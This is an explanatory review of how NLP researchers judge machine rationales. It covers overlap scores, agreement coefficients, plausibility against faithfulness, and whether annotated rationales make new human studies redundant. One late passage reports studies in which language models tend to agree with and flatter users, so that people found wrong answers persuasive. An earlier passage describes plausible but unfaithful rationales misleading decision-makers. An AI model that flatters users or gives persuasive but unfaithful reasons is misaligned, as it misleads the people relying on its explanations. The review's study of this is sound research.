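# Human Evaluation of Machine Rationales When Annotated Rationales Already Exist

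## Two ways to judge a machine rationale

A machine rationale is the evidence or reason a system gives for its answer. Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds systems to classify text and answer questions about it, want rationales because their best models are opaque. A neural network that labels a film review "negative", for example, does not show why. When a system does give a rationale, one way to judge its quality is to recruit people to rate or use it. If the people who labelled the dataset also recorded their own reasons, a program can instead compare the machine's rationale with theirs, with little extra effort. Where such records exist, one can reasonably ask whether a new study with human judges adds anything.

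Rationales come in two main forms. A highlighted rationale (many papers write "extractive") consists of words selected from the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets with human explanations, gives the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". Those two phrases are the rationale for the label "negative". A written rationale is free text in the explainer's own words. In an example from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), an adult holds a stick in one sentence and an adult walks away empty-handed in the other. The annotator's reason for the label "contradiction" is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A written rationale can bring in knowledge that the input lacks, here the fact that holding something takes hands.

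### How datasets came to hold rationales

Annotated rationales, which many papers call "gold", began as material for training classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators of film reviews to highlight the phrases that would tell someone whether to see the film. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, at an average of 8.55 phrases each. They then made copies of each review with one phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident in its answer on each copy than on the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. A rationale used for training only has to point at useful evidence, and the guidelines did not require annotators to find all of it: "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything."

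Camburu and colleagues crowdsourced the practice and added written explanations. They started from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Workers saw a pair and its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

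In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gathered seven of these collections into a benchmark, a shared set of tasks and scores that research groups use to compare their models. The annotated rationales thus became a common standard for judging machine ones. The inputs range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens (words and punctuation marks) to clinical-trial reports averaging 4,761. Some of the original annotators had stopped once they had marked enough evidence, so the team hired people to mark all the evidence in parts of three datasets.

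In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) applied annotated rationales to a more contested question, whether a social media post is hateful, offensive or normal. Three workers labelled each of 20,148 posts. Where the majority chose "hateful" or "offensive", two or three workers also highlighted the words supporting the label, and the researchers averaged the highlights into one set of word weights. Averaging is one form of aggregation, which is any rule that turns several annotators' rationales into one. Majority vote keeps the words that most annotators marked, and union keeps the words that anyone marked, so the same highlights can yield quite different standards.

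In all of these datasets, the annotators justified the target label, which is the label the dataset treats as correct. A model explains the label it predicted, which may differ. The target label can also be questionable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain test posts on which a model's prediction differed from the target label and found 335 of the cases problematic.

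### Plausibility and faithfulness

A rationale can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness, terms that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing people find the rationale as a reason for the model's output, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced that output. A system that has learned from human explanations may generate fluent, persuasive reasons that have nothing to do with its own prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing rationale, and takes the rationale for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case in that setting.

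Researchers test faithfulness on the model itself. DeYoung and colleagues use two scores. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full input x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the input with the rationale removed:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both calculated from the model's confidence, without human opinion. Comprehensiveness is high when removing the rationale makes the model less confident. Sufficiency is low, which is the better result, when the rationale alone keeps the model nearly as confident as the whole text did. If a rationale for the film review contained only "extraordinarily horrendous", the remaining text would still include the reviewer's refusal to waste words. The model might well stay confident in "negative", and comprehensiveness would then be low.

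Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot judge whether a rationale is faithful, they say, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the rationale. Scoring against human-supplied labels also brings in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. Ratings by new judges and comparisons with annotated rationales therefore both measure plausibility. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) present these as alternative ways to measure it, either by similarity to annotated rationales or by asking people whether a rationale makes sense for the prediction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, along with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

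### Overlap scores

An overlap score measures how closely a highlighted machine rationale matches the annotated one. M is the set of tokens that the machine marked, and A is the set that the annotator marked. |M ∩ A| is the number of tokens that both marked, and |M ∪ A| is the number that at least one of them marked.

- token precision = |M ∩ A| / |M|
- token recall = |M ∩ A| / |A|
- token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
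- intersection over union (IoU) = |M ∩ A| / |M ∪ A|

Suppose the annotator and the machine each marked four words, and three of those words were the same. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. The two sets together contain five different words, so IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. On a single text, either score can be calculated from the other, since F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

The score that DeYoung and colleagues call IoU F1 compares whole phrases. A phrase that the machine marked counts as a match if its IoU with some annotated phrase exceeds 0.5, and F1 is then calculated from the number of matches. Three small cases show how far this score can differ from token F1.

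| Annotator marked | Machine marked | Token F1 | IoU of all marked words | IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one phrase of four words | one phrase of four words, three shared | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1 |
| one phrase of four words | one phrase of four words, two shared | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| one phrase of five words | the first two and the last two of the five | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the last case the machine missed a single word in the middle, but that split its rationale into two fragments, each with an IoU of only 0.4. The choice of score can also change which model's rationales count as more human-like. DeYoung and colleagues ran two versions of one model on film reviews, one trained with annotated rationales and one trained on labels alone. The version trained with rationales did better on IoU F1 (0.124 against 0.012) but worse on token F1 (0.285 against 0.322).

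Some later papers define IoU F1 less clearly. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a score with a threshold, but the formula in their appendix, 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), equals token F1. They report clearly different values for the two scores, so their IoU F1 results probably don't come from that formula.

Many explanation methods give every token a graded weight instead of selecting a fixed set of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues score these methods with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A program lowers a cut-off from the highest weight to the lowest, treats the tokens above it as the rationale at each step, and records precision and recall. The area under the curve is 1 when every annotated token has a higher weight than every unannotated one. Random weights score above zero, and their score varies with the dataset. On a set of commonsense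 questions they scored 0.594, so an AUPRC of 0.6 there is barely better than chance. The model's attention weights (the weights with which a network combines information from different tokens) scored 0.606 on the same questions.

The same experiments show that one method can be more plausible than another but less faithful. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better with the annotators than LIME, a method that alters the input repeatedly and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Attention had an AUPRC of 0.417, compared with 0.280 for LIME. But LIME was better at finding the words that the model depended on, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention.

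### Agreement coefficients

Overlap can also be measured between two people, but raw agreement between them is misleadingly high. Most words in a text belong to nobody's rationale, and two annotators agree on those without trying. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each marked items at random, at their own usual rate. Take the two four-word rationales with three words in common and suppose that two annotators produced them from a text of twenty words. They agree on 18 words (three that both marked, fifteen that neither did), so p_o is 0.90. Each marked a fifth of the text, so p_e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

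Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing judgements and with ordered scales, where ratings of 4 and 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. The same coefficients can therefore measure agreement among annotators who highlight words and among judges who rate rationales.

There is no fixed threshold for good agreement. DeYoung and colleagues describe agreement on rationales as substantial or better in datasets with kappas as low as 0.62, while Mathew and colleagues present an alpha of 0.46 as high for hate speech. A coefficient also measures only consistency, so judges who make the same mistake still count as agreeing.

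### Human studies, and where stored annotations fit

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients using the system's explanations. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace specialists. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human experiments and relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses.

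Studies in which people judge or use rationales mostly follow one of four formats:

- In a rating study, judges score each rationale on a scale, often from 1 to 5.
- In a preference study, judges see two rationales and choose the better one.
- In forward simulation, a person sees the input and the rationale and guesses what the model predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct.
- In a task-performance study, people do a job with the system's help, such as answering trivia questions, and researchers measure how well they do it.

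These formats differ in how much they could add to an annotation. Muscato and colleagues asked five judges to rate plausibility by whether they would select similar words to justify the label, with the top mark for highlights that closely match a human's choice. That is close to estimating an overlap score by eye. (The judges also rated faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue people cannot do.) Forward simulation and task performance measure what a reader can do with a rationale, which similarity to an annotation does not measure directly.

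A rationale can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and would perform better, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answer.

Comparison with stored annotations does not fit neatly into any of the three levels, because people supplied the standard but nobody new looks at the machine's rationale. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that functionally-grounded evaluation "requires no human experiments". By that wording, an overlap score is functional, since a program computes it from existing data. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) suggests otherwise. It calls a benchmark "human-grounded" in its title and paraphrases the functional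 level as "no human research is involved", which would seem to rule out a score built on annotators' work.

The classification matters because Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functional evaluation most appropriate after human experiments, or something similar, have validated the proxy. If overlap is a functional proxy, someone first has to show that rationales with high overlap also do well with people. But if overlap is already human-grounded, the annotators have already supplied the human judgment, and a second study needs further justification.

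## The argument that a new study is redundant, and the reply from subjectivity

Suppose a research group has a new method for highlighting the words behind a classifier's decisions, and a dataset whose annotators have already highlighted the words behind theirs. The group could recruit judges to say whether the machine's highlights make sense. The case for not bothering runs as follows:

1. A human study of plausibility asks what people accept as a reason for a label.
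2. The annotators have already recorded what people give as reasons for that label.
3. The closer a machine rationale comes to that record, the more acceptable people would find it.
4. So new judges would only supply what a program can already compute, and paying them is a waste.

Researchers who score rationales by overlap alone seldom defend the choice, so these premises reconstruct a defence that would fit their practice. Sen, Samory and colleagues come close to stating it in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*. They describe a habit of treating people's answers as ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. By this reasoning, if human labels are ground truth for predictions, then human rationales should be ground truth for explanations. They call this intuitive in many cases but spend most of the paper on its problems.

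A related argument appears in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models. It reports that Petsiuk and colleagues suggested evaluation without people is more objective and saves time. But they were recommending tests of the classifier's own decision-making, which need no annotations. Their suggestion supports leaving out human judges, but it doesn't support premise 3.

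### What stored annotations have going for them

The clearest advantage is that the annotations only have to be paid for once. DeYoung and colleagues published what they paid for the exhaustive annotations in their benchmark. The totals below are calculated from their figures. They exclude any platform fees and assume that both film-review annotators read all 200 reviews.

| Texts | Annotators | Minutes per document | Pay | Total |
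|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 film reviews | two fluent English speakers | 5 | $8.50 an hour | about $283 |
| 199 Wikipedia documents with yes/no questions | three crowd workers per document | 21 | $1.50 per document | about $896 |
| 125 clinical-trial reports | one medical professional per report | 31 | $13 per report | $1,625 |

The annotations cost about $2,800 and took about 300 hours of work. The crowd workers earned about $4.30 an hour. The team had not expected the task to take so long and says it did not intend the low rate. Any group can now score any number of methods against these annotations without paying for more annotation.

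Every new human study costs money. Comparing ten methods in pairs on 200 reviews, with three judges for each comparison, takes 45 × 200 × 3 = 27,000 judgements. Rating each method separately takes only 6,000, but an eleventh method still needs another 600.

Overlap scores are also reproducible. Anyone with the same highlights and annotations will get the same F1, whereas a second panel of judges may not repeat the first panel's ratings. Researchers can also use overlap scores to compare methods published years apart by the same standard. This advantage is weaker than it looks, because researchers often drop the texts that their model misclassified. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) point out in *QUACKIE* that different classifiers then end up with different test sets.

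The saving also depends on whether the stored annotations are fit for the purpose. DeYoung's team had to hire people because some of the existing rationales were incomplete. A group in that position is choosing between two new rounds of human work, so the argument that the information already exists doesn't apply.

### How recent papers rely on them

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, present MaRC, a method that searches for a small set of words that keeps a trained classifier confident in its answer, while the rest of the text supports that answer as little as possible. They ran MaRC and nine other methods, some of them variants of each other, on film reviews and compared the highlights with the exhaustive annotations. MaRC had the highest token F1 (0.473, against 0.425 to 0.436 for the others) and the highest IoU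 F1 (0.163, against 0.125 for the runner-up).

Brinner and Zarrieß conclude from these overlap scores that MaRC is the best method for obtaining rationales that match human intuition. They justify the measure with a claim much like premise 3, that strong overlap with annotators is "a good indicator that sensible rationales have been selected".

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, apply the same standard to large language models that explain their own answers. They tested four fairly small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters). In the sentiment and forced-labour tasks, they asked each model to classify a text and, if it answered correctly, to pick out the words that supported its answer. In the climate task, the models marked evidence for or against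 a claim and then judged the claim.

Brandl and Eberle treat the human rationales as ground truth and measure plausibility as Cohen's kappa between the words in the model's rationales and the words the annotators marked. They prefer kappa to F1 because F1 does not correct for chance agreement and tends to be higher when annotators mark a larger share of the text.

| Texts | Kappa between models and annotators |
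|---|---|
| English film-review sentences | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles, evidence of physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News articles, evidence of excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News articles, evidence of abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News articles, evidence of abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Wikipedia evidence for or against climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

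The climate figures are low, but the three human annotators also agreed little with each other, with an average kappa of 0.36. (The comparison is rough because the models' scores are against the averaged annotations and cover only the statements the models classified correctly.) Brandl and Eberle suggest that keywords explain the results for the news articles. Articles about overtime contain telltale words such as "hours", while the evidence for abuse of vulnerability is mostly in general words such as "workers".

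A kappa of 0.12 to 0.17 could mean that the models picked poor reasons, or that the articles contain many good reasons and the models and annotators picked different ones. Kappa can't distinguish these cases, but people who looked at the models' highlights might be able to. Brandl and Eberle note among their study's limitations that earlier work on written rationales found that people do not necessarily prefer the human ones. If that also holds for highlights, premise 3 is doubtful.

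Evaluation without human judges is common well beyond these two papers. Stumpf, in a talk titled *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, says that many studies of explainable AI include no human evaluation. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, attribute this to the time and difficulty of running human trials. That practical reason for skipping a study would apply even if the study would produce new information.

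### Three claims inside "subjective"

Critics reply that annotations are too subjective to serve as the standard. "Subjective" covers at least three claims here, which undermine different premises.

Some researchers claim that annotators choose different reasons for the same label. Sen and colleagues argue that people annotate from their own experience, especially on contested matters such as sexism, and that researchers should not dismiss the resulting disagreement as noise. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a single reference explanation can reduce several valid perspectives to one.

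This weakens premise 2. A dataset records the reasons two or three annotators gave, and generalizing from them to "people" requires further evidence. But a dataset builder could address this without a panel of judges, by collecting rationales from more annotators and giving a machine credit for matching any of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend something similar, with metrics that allow for several valid explanations and domain experts who validate those metrics.

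The reason an annotator states may also be incomplete, or may not be the real one. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) draws on psychology for both points. People can often predict what they cannot explain. We expect a car to start when we turn the ignition switch, but few of us could explain in detail why it does. People who do explain leave steps out. In one of the paper's examples from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes men who appear to be at a gay pride festival, and the second describes men attending a festival. The annotator justifies the label "entailment" by writing that the men are attending the festival, which just repeats the conclusion. Highlights leave out even more, since they mark the evidence without showing how it leads to the label.

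As for real reasons, Tan cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for example, people may use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race.

Tan also shows that annotators for different datasets followed different instructions. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important phrases that would tell someone to see a film, while another team asked for all the words that reflect a sentiment. Annotators following these instructions would highlight different amounts of text and arguably different kinds of evidence. In personal attack detection, a harmless comment contains no evidence to highlight.

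Tan concludes that researchers should be sceptical about using human explanations as ground truth. But the redundancy argument hardly depends on whether an annotator's stated reason was the real one, because Premise 1 is about what people accept as a reason. An annotator may have decided that a review was negative from its first line and then highlighted a better phrase further down, which other readers would still accept as a reason. The missing steps and missing evidence are more of a problem, because a machine loses precision when it marks sound evidence that the annotator left out.

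Premise 2 fails altogether where people don't know the answer. Tan distinguishes tasks where a model imitates human judgement from tasks where it might discover patterns people have missed, such as predicting which messages will become popular. Sen and colleagues make a similar point about researchers who use models to find new patterns in text. For such researchers, a rationale that matched existing human intuition might be the least interesting result.

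The remaining claim is that the same rationale may convince one reader and not another. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as dependent on the user's knowledge and bias. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson finds convincing but a doctor recognises as flawed.

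This undermines premise 1, because people differ in what they accept. It also limits premise 3 to readers who resemble the annotators. Brandl and Eberle acknowledge that legal scholars might have marked the forced-labour articles differently. The medical professionals who annotated the clinical-trial reports, by contrast, are probably quite similar to the people who would use such a system.

### Giving a reason and accepting one

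Strout and colleagues make an objection to premise 3 that does not depend on subjectivity. They argue that a machine's explanation can differ from the human one and still justify the decision well, so people should judge it directly. This argument would hold even if every annotator marked the same words. They then asked crowd workers to choose between the rationales of two models.

In the film review with the phrases "extraordinarily horrendous" and "waste any more words on it", F1 would be zero if the annotator had marked only the first phrase and the machine only the second. But few readers would call the second phrase a bad reason for the label "negative".

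Overlap scores can also be too high. Sen and colleagues use the sentence "He's not too bad", where the annotator marks "not", "too" and "bad" as the reason for a positive label. One machine marks "not" and "bad", and another "too" and "bad". Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so both get an F1 of 0.8, even though the second machine reversed the meaning by leaving out "not".

The problem arises because annotators give reasons, while judges accept or reject them, and people can accept a reason they would never have given. Only studies with both kinds of score can show how often this happens with real rationales, and whether it happens often enough to change which method scores best.

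### Whether subjectivity favours new judges

An obvious weakness of the subjectivity reply is that the new judges are people too. If annotators highlight different words because their backgrounds and values differ, judges with different backgrounds will probably give different ratings. Three judges are as small a sample as three annotators, and an average rating can hide a minority view just as a majority vote over highlights can. Subjectivity alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a new study, since it is as much a reason to doubt the ratings as the annotations.

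Annotators who give different rationales may still accept each other's. Suppose a review contains two equally good phrases of the same length, and each annotator marks one at random. Any two annotators will agree only half the time, so the task will look very subjective. A machine that marks one of the phrases will have an average F1 of 0.5 against individual annotators. But if every reader would accept either phrase, a panel of judges would approve the machine's choice every time. The annotators disagreed about which good phrase to mark, and the judges don't have to make that choice.

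Now suppose that half of all readers find a post hateful because of one word, and the other half think the word is harmless in context. New judges would split as the annotators did, and the study would cost money to find a disagreement already in the dataset. So whether new judges help depends on the kind of disagreement, and a low agreement coefficient among annotators does not show which kind it is.

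Judges may also accept explanations too readily. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They suggest this is partly because models tend to agree with and flatter their users. Annotators who recorded their reasons before any machine output existed cannot have been swayed by it. This favours stored annotations, at least for written rationales, which can persuade through fluent prose. It probably matters less for highlights, which contain only words from the input.

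A new study can also recruit the people who will use the system, such as content moderators or doctors, when the original annotators were crowd workers. This is a good reason to recruit new participants, but the group still has to decide what to ask them. It could have them rate each new method's rationales, or pay them once to annotate the test set and then score each method by its overlap with their annotations.

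### What neither method measures

Overlap scores and judges' ratings both measure plausibility, so neither side of this dispute is testing whether the model relied on the rationale.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains why overlap with annotated rationales does not show how a model works. The annotations express prior knowledge that is independent of the model, and the model's mechanism may not match it. If a classifier had learned to recognise bad films by one actor's name, a faithful rationale would highlight that name and score badly against annotators who had marked insults. Judges would probably reject it for the same reason.

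Better annotations would not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, nobody can label a model's true reasons. Annotations are an especially poor guide to wrong predictions because they justify a different label from the one the model predicted.

The results from Brinner and Zarrieß show that overlap can be a poor guide to faithfulness. The nine methods they compared with MaRC had token F1 scores within 0.011 of each other, but their comprehensiveness scores, which measure how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, ranged from 0.246 to 0.728. (The top scorer, Shapley value sampling, has a built-in advantage because it computes its weights in much the same way as comprehensiveness is measured.) A group that chose among these nine by overlap would be choosing almost at random with respect to comprehensiveness.

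Brandl and Eberle also tested methods that use a model's gradients or internal signals to assign importance to each token, and found a more extreme mismatch. These methods often gave the most weight to formatting tokens, such as the special marker at the start of a text. The model needs these tokens for its internal processing, but no annotator would highlight them and no judge would accept them as evidence of forced labour.

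Some researchers object to plausibility as a goal at all, including Jin, Li and Hamarneh in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that it was right. A developer who optimises for plausibility therefore has a different goal from the user, which the paper calls an ethical issue.

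This objection seems too broad as a general rule. Sen and colleagues point out that a content moderator might want to know how well a model replicates the way people use evidence to make decisions, and comparing its rationales with human ones is useful for that. The objection is much more convincing when a user will take the rationale as an account of the model's actual reasoning.

Rychener and colleagues tried to build a reference rationale that does not depend on anyone's opinion about reasons. They took datasets of questions and passages and had models predict whether a passage contained the answer. When a model correctly predicted that it did, the sentence with the answer served as the reference. To check this, they showed that removing that sentence reduced the model's confidence far more than removing the rest of the passage did.

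People had marked where each answer was, so the method still uses human work, but they didn't have to say why a label is right. It also works only for tasks built this way. In the original question-answering dataset, one sentence was enough to find the answer in only 86.4% of cases, so the reference is likely to be incomplete for some of the rest.

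## How much annotated rationales vary with the annotator, the instructions and the aggregation

Existing annotated rationales can replace new human judgments only if another team would have collected roughly the same rationales. If other workers, or the same workers given different instructions, would have highlighted different words, a method's overlap score partly reflects the dataset builders' choices.

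Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested this with controlled experiments. They took 100 texts from each of two datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative) and CoS-E (multiple-choice commonsense questions). They kept only texts whose label was correct and obvious, so disagreement about the answer should have had little effect. For each text, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the correct answer and marked every word as important or unimportant.

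### Careful and careless workers

Chiang and Lee first varied the workers' approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. The instructions warned that an annotation with no marked words would be worthless to the worker, because the researchers would reject it. Even so, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations from workers with approval rates above 80% were empty. Among workers with rates above 95%, only about 1.7% submitted an empty one. (The first figure counts annotations and the second counts workers, so the comparison is loose.)

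A program can filter out empty annotations, but other bad ones are harder to catch. At every approval level, some workers marked only the first words of a text, missed obviously important words, or chose mostly punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"). Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work. For the remaining experiments, Chiang and Lee picked workers by hand after a trial of ten similar tasks.

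Some of the disagreement in a crowdsourced dataset comes from carelessness, and agreement coefficients don't separate this from sincere differences of opinion. This weakens the subjectivity reply a little, because low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the task is subjective. But it doesn't help the redundancy argument, because careless annotations are a bad standard for judging machine rationales.

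Users of a dataset often can't tell how much variation to expect in its rationales. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark and found that three described the annotators and their pay but not the detailed instructions, while the other four gave the instructions but didn't describe the annotators or their pay.

### What the instructions ask for

With the hand-picked workers, Chiang and Lee compared seven versions of the task. Four had vague instructions to mark "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more had instructions to mark parts that support the answer, along with four worked examples that highlighted either as few words as possible or whole phrases. The last version defined a word as important if removing it would make the worker less confident in the answer.

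| Instructions | Words marked, SST-2 | Words marked, CoS-E | Stop words among them, SST-2 | Stop words among them, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 32% | 21% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 43% | 17% | 24% |
| Parts that support | 32% | 30% | 24% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| Examples with a minimum of words | 36% | 33% | 24% | 16% |
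| Examples with whole phrases | 45% | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Removal definition | 21% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

On the film reviews, workers who saw whole-phrase examples marked more than twice as much text as workers who had the removal definition. The vague wordings had no consistent effect. Changing "support" to "critical for predicting" in the request for words made rationales shorter on SST-2 and longer on CoS-E.

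The instructions also affected agreement. On SST-2, workers given the removal definition agreed with each other much more than workers in any other group did. Worked examples did not raise agreement. Workers given different instructions mostly agreed poorly with each other, although the words marked under the removal definition tended to be a subset of those the others marked. This suggests that the definition mainly leads workers to leave out optional words.

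Most of these patterns disappeared on CoS-E, where agreement was higher overall. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions are shorter and people share common sense more than taste in films.

### How the instructions change a method's score

Chiang and Lee then scored five explanation methods against each set of annotations. Three of the methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in a word's internal representation. The other two are LIME and Occlusion. Occlusion masks one word at a time and records the change in the output. For each text, a method highlighted as many words as the three workers had marked on average. Its score was its Cohen's kappa with the worker it matched best.

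| Method | SST-2, removal definition | SST-2, whole-phrase examples | SST-2, range over all seven | CoS-E, range over all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradient | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Smooth Gradient | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.55–0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26–0.34 | 0.29–0.32 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.18–0.25 |

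Integrated Gradient ranked first on SST-2 under the removal definition and under "parts that support", and third under the other five versions. Occlusion had one of its two best scores under the removal definition, where workers imagine removing text much as Occlusion does, but it still scored well below the gradient methods.

The rest of the ranking was more stable. On SST-2, all three gradient methods beat Occlusion and LIME under every version. On CoS-E, Gradient and Smooth Gradient led by a wide margin whatever the instructions, though the model there was right only 48.5% of the time, so its explanations may be of little use. Researchers could therefore have used any of the seven sets to show that plain gradients beat LIME. To choose between plain gradients and Integrated Gradient, they would have needed to know which instructions suited their purpose.

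Chiang and Lee give no confidence intervals for these scores, and with 100 texts a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 could be noise. The drop of 0.13 for Integrated Gradient is less likely to be noise.

One remedy for this is to re-annotate the texts under a more precise definition, which is cheap for texts this short. Chiang and Lee paid 8 cents per annotation, so at that rate three annotations for each of 100 texts would cost $24 before platform fees. A panel of judges isn't the obvious remedy, since judges also need instructions.

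### Whose rationales

Researchers who hand-pick good workers still have to decide which good workers to pick. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited annotators in six groups: Black, Latino and White people, each split at about age 36. One person from each group annotated each text. The texts came from SST-2, CoS-E and DynaSent (sentences from customer reviews). After exclusions, 744 annotators remained, with about ten texts each.

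Unlike most dataset builders, Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose the label before marking their evidence. They compared rationales only on texts where all six groups had chosen the same label. That left 209 of 480 texts in DynaSent, 152 of 263 in SST-2 and 161 of 500 in CoS-E.

Rationales differed between groups even on these texts. White annotators' rationales were on average closer to everyone else's, and young Black annotators' rationales were furthest from the others on both sentiment datasets. Young Black annotators marked the least text in SST-2 (25% of the words, against 30% overall), which would lower their overlap with anyone. But they marked slightly more than average in DynaSent, so length doesn't explain the difference there.

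Jakobsen and colleagues also compared the annotators with 16 language models and report that the models aligned better with older and White annotators. This result is less secure because they measured alignment with token F1, which does not correct for chance. If a model and an annotator each mark 30% of a text at random, precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.3. The 16 models averaged 0.29 with one of the two explanation methods, roughly what random highlights of that length would score. The average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054.

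The amount of text that people marked could also account for much of the apparent age bias, because longer rationales raise F1 by chance alone. On the sentiment datasets, older annotators marked more words than younger ones within each ethnic group, and the models matched them better. The only exception to both patterns was White annotators in SST-2.

On CoS-E, groups of annotators differed little in how closely they matched the models. But annotators agreed with each other less on CoS-E than on DynaSent, and Jakobsen and colleagues suggest this is because common sense depends on a person's background. Chiang and Lee found higher agreement on CoS-E than on film reviews and gave the opposite explanation. The findings may conflict because Chiang and Lee kept only easy questions, while Jakobsen and colleagues drew on a harder part of the dataset.

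The two studies used the same removal definition for CoS-E, but Chiang and Lee's workers marked 20% of the words and Jakobsen and colleagues' annotators marked 33%. Precise wording evidently doesn't keep rationales the same length when the annotators and the questions change.

Demographic differences are more visible in some kinds of reason-giving than in others. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) reports an exploratory analysis of why people thought factual claims were accurate or inaccurate. The type of reason was significantly associated with gender (p = 0.009) but not with political party (p = 0.12) or ethnicity (p = 0.47).

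### One label, several reasons

People from the same group can also choose the same label for different reasons. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked at least ten people to label each of 122 sentence pairs and explain their choices. In one pair, the speaker in the first sentence is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator called this a contradiction because the speaker mentions winter, not summer. Another chose the same label, reasoning that someone who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer.

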